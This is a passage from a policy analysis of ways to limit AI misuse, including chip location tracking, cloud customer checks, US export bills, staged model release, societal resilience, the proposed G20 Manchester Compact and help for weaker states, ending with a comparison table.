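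Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen (2026), in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, compared pings with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. They prefer pings, with site visits to follow up suspicious results, partly because the cost of visits grows faster as the number of chips increases. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET for an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not always from Singapore.

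CSET concludes that the system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns of serious shortcomings that have had too little attention. A ping shows where a chip is but not who is using it, and a missing reply doesn't prove smuggling, because the chip may have broken down or be in storage.

The chip industry has given conflicting answers about whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking that Congress was considering "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the idea, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", though he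 had nothing in writing.

Nvidia's actions have since provided stronger evidence. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its free tracking tool. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers.

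The United States could introduce location checks almost alone by making them a condition of export. These checks would mainly affect people who smuggle chips in bulk.

### Checking who rents them

A chip in Malaysia can respond correctly to every location ping while a banned customer in another country uses it remotely. To catch this, cloud companies would have to find out who their customers are, who owns them and why they want so much computing power.

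An unusually large order can be a clue that the buyer is acting for someone else. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that ByteDance gained access to about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani had previously owned about $100 million of hardware. Such rentals were mostly lawful at the time, so nobody needed to hide the customer. Still, a supplier could have learned who would use the chips by asking Aolani why it needed so many.

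Customers can lie. The committee describes how the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made nearly three million parts for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, that ended up with Huawei, which was under strict American export restrictions. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. If one of the world's most closely watched manufacturers can miss this, a small cloud company may miss it too. But a cloud company has an advantage because it keeps the chips, while a factory loses sight of its goods once it ships them. A customer who wants to train a frontier model in the cloud has to keep up the lie for months.

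A bill introduced in June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Voluntary reporting places little burden on companies, but it adds least at those that would rather not know about misuse, where reporting is most needed.

### The two American bills in December 2026

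The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. The version that a House committee approved in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. It allowed several kinds, including pings and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. A June amendment by Representative Huizenga (2026) begins by ordering a study of which mechanisms would work.

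The Supermicro case gave the bill some of its momentum. The committee approved it a week after the indictment, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. In August the White House still opposed it, according to Semafor. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The last approval needed came on 3 December, the day of Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

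*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill text released on 8 December would require businesses to track their chips. The House had not yet voted, but the tracking rules have a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The Remote Access Security Act, which was still before the Senate in August, covers renting computing power. BIS's November rule already restricts much of this renting, but it relies on the bureau's authority over chips. The act would give BIS authority over the renting as well, including the power to impose penalties, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that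 the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

Part of the bill may become law through other legislation. The Overwatch Act addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. A later administration would find it harder to drop a requirement set in law than one that existed only as a BIS rule.

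### Nonproliferation or preparation?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes chip controls part of a broader plan modelled on nuclear policy. The plan would treat advanced chips somewhat like fissile material, with governments tracking each one, and would protect the weights of the most capable models from theft and release. These nonproliferation measures are aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states. For rival powers, the paper proposes deterrence, in which each side could sabotage the other's attempt to dominate through AI. It argues that the United States and China both have reason to keep dangerous models from terrorists, as rival nuclear powers had reason to keep bombs from them.

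Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, rejects nonproliferation as a long-term answer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). As the cost of reaching an AI ability falls, a government that wants to keep that ability scarce has to control smaller and smaller amounts of computing power. Eventually it would have to supervise ordinary computers and research, which Toner considers unrealistic and authoritarian.

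The table illustrates how quickly this could happen if training a model with some dangerous ability initially takes 10^26 FLOP and that requirement halves every nine months, as it did for image recognition.

| Years after the first such model | Training compute needed, in FLOP | H100s that could supply it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 7,900 |
| 3 | 6 × 10^24 | 500 |
| 6 | 4 × 10^23 | 31 |
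| 9 | 2 × 10^22 | 2 |

After three years, a data centre below the November rule's limit of about 760 H100s could do the training. After nine years, two chips would be enough. Real progress won't be this smooth, and reproducing an ability with less computing power might prove harder than it was for image recognition. On the other hand, the table leaves out better chips and the possibility that somebody publishes the weights.

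Toner's alternative is to use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its spread to nearly everyone. Tests of frontier models can show governments which abilities are likely to spread, so they can prepare. Chip controls may still be worthwhile in this view if they lengthen the buffer, so the two sides agree more than Toner's title suggests. They disagree about whether governments should keep tightening the controls once the buffer runs out.

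A buffer may be too short to rely on. In cybersecurity it lasted about five months, from Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The US government took 18 months to replace its policy on screening DNA orders, and the new one doesn't fully apply until October 2027. If AI's ability to help with biological weapons spread as quickly as its hacking skill has, officials would still be drafting the rules when it became widely available.

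Hendrycks and colleagues therefore have the better argument about harms that are hard to defend against, such as an engineered disease, where even a short delay is valuable, while Toner has the better argument about harms that need little computing power. Neither side can point to a full test, because no government tracks every advanced chip and the nuclear precedent depends on a physical material, which can't be downloaded.

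### Restraint by developers

A developer can act before any export rule applies, because it decides who gets a model first. In a staged release, it lets a few testers or defenders use the model, then gives customers access through its own servers, and publishes the weights last. It can stop at any stage before publishing the weights.

A staged release delays misuse only until another developer releases something similar. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages. It published a small version in February and larger ones in May and August, then released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had already published their own version of the full model.

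Several Chinese and American companies now compete to publish the best open-weight model. This is a serious problem because if five of them hold back and a sixth does not, everyone can download the sixth company's model. But there are few such companies, and most are in China or the United States. The two governments have no agreement to test models for a few dangerous abilities before publication, but such an agreement would cover most of the strongest open-weight models and leave the great majority of releases alone.

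Boulanin and colleagues propose a broader kind of restraint, which they call responsible innovation. When designing a product, developers would consider how people might misuse it, including in fields the developers know little about, and would change the product or its release to reduce the risk. For example, a company that makes tracking software for camera drones could ask a specialist in armed conflict who else might want it.

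This approach reaches people whom chip controls and frontier testing miss, since much repurposing starts with small, specialised products. It is also weakest among those people, because the smaller firms in the SIPRI study rarely made dual-use risks a priority. Boulanin and colleagues add that university teaching on responsible AI remains limited, and that most civil society guidance is in English. The guidance seldom discusses international security, apart from weapons.

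Being careful also costs a firm money that a careless competitor saves. Boulanin and colleagues accept this and conclude that self-governance won't be enough. They want governments to set minimum standards, build national testing facilities and give small companies practical help. They also recommend that senior academics set an example and that students discuss misuse in their technical classes. Their work drew on more than 200 experts, so it is good evidence of what developers say they do, but it doesn't measure whether these practices have reduced misuse.

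### Making society harder to harm

Resilience means reducing the damage when somebody misuses AI, and it doesn't depend on where they got the model. Hospitals can repair software quickly and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. Health services can watch for new outbreaks and prepare to make vaccines. Election officials can agree in advance how to respond to a forged recording in the last days of a campaign.

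In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change, so they also call for institutional reforms. If they are right, defenders may have somewhat longer than the few months between a closed model and a comparable open one, because attackers also need time to organise around a new tool. This is less reassuring for cybercrime, where a single operator using Claude Code attacked at least 17 organisations.

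The strongest argument for resilience is how widely it applies. A country can begin without anyone else's agreement, and the same backups help against a teenager, a ransomware gang and a foreign intelligence service. Its weakness is that organisations put off preparing even when they have been warned. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows. The affected hospitals had still not installed it two months later, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England, according to Britain's National Audit Office.

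WannaCry is more a reason to fund resilience and assign responsibility for it than a reason to reject it. AI can help, as it did when Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but somebody still has to install each repair. Resilience also wouldn't prevent some harms. A vaccine takes months to make and distribute even when it is designed quickly, and a village can't easily protect itself from drones.

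### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is mainly about keeping humans in control of AI and addresses repurposing only indirectly. Disclosure of incidents would probably help most against repurposing, because a government that learns how criminals misused a model abroad can warn likely targets at home.

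The G20 matches the supply of AI fairly well. Its members include the United States, China, France and South Korea, which are home to nearly all the leading open-weight developers, and the main source of drone parts is also a member. But Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, is not a member, and neither are Singapore and Malaysia, where many rented chips are located. The Netherlands takes part mainly through the European Union.

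A group this broad can usually agree only on something mild. In 2019 the G20, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed principles for "human-centred" AI, but the principles are not binding. Britain may also struggle to ask other countries for more than it has done itself. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

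A mild agreement could still be worth having if it puts officials who test models or investigate misuse in regular contact. The gain would be modest and would depend on the United States and China, neither of which signed the February 2026 declaration on military AI.

### Help for states that can't enforce the rules

Some governments would enforce controls if they had trained customs officers, laboratories and people who can recognise a restricted chip. When smugglers pick the easiest route, helping the weakest of these governments can do more than strengthening the rest. In the earlier example of ten transit countries, raising the weakest one's catch rate from 10% to 50% would stop more smuggling than perfect enforcement in the other nine.

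For nuclear, chemical and biological goods, the UN committee that oversees Resolution 1540 already matches states that ask for assistance with others that offer it. A similar arrangement for AI could include shared lists of suspicious buyers, training in recognising servers, and access to independent tests of models. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that international organisations help states pool resources for testing.

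Money and training achieve little if a government profits from the trade and doesn't want to stop it. The helpers then have to offer something in return, such as reliable access to chips for the country's own universities and companies. This would partly answer the complaint that export controls give rule-abiding countries nothing. It would also cost much less than most chip projects, though nobody has tested it for AI.

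### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Ingredient it acts on | States that must join | Whom it could stop or slow | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Compute | The United States, with cooperation from host countries | Large-scale smugglers and their customers | Technical studies, and a company tool with no start date for compulsory use |
| Customer checks by cloud firms | Compute | The United States and the main hosts of data centres | States and companies that rent thousands of chips | American rule in force only since November 2026 |
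| Nonproliferation of chips and weights | Compute and models | All major chip suppliers and model developers | Rogue states, and terrorists until an ability becomes cheap | Success with nuclear material, a poor match for weights |
| Staged release and testing | Models | The United States and China, for most leading models | Anyone who depends on downloaded models, for a time | Months of warning in cybersecurity |
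| Responsible innovation | Models and specialised products | Any state can start, but competition favours common standards | People who misuse products in foreseeable ways | Expert consultations, no measured effect on misuse |
| Societal resilience | None, as it limits the damage | One | All kinds of attacker, to different degrees | Good for known software flaws, weak for forgeries and drones |
| Manchester Compact | Models, mainly through disclosure and checks | The G20 | Few directly | None yet |
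| Help for weaker states | Materials and chips in transit | Donors and the weakest transit states | Smugglers who choose the easiest route | Existing programmes for other weapons, none for AI |
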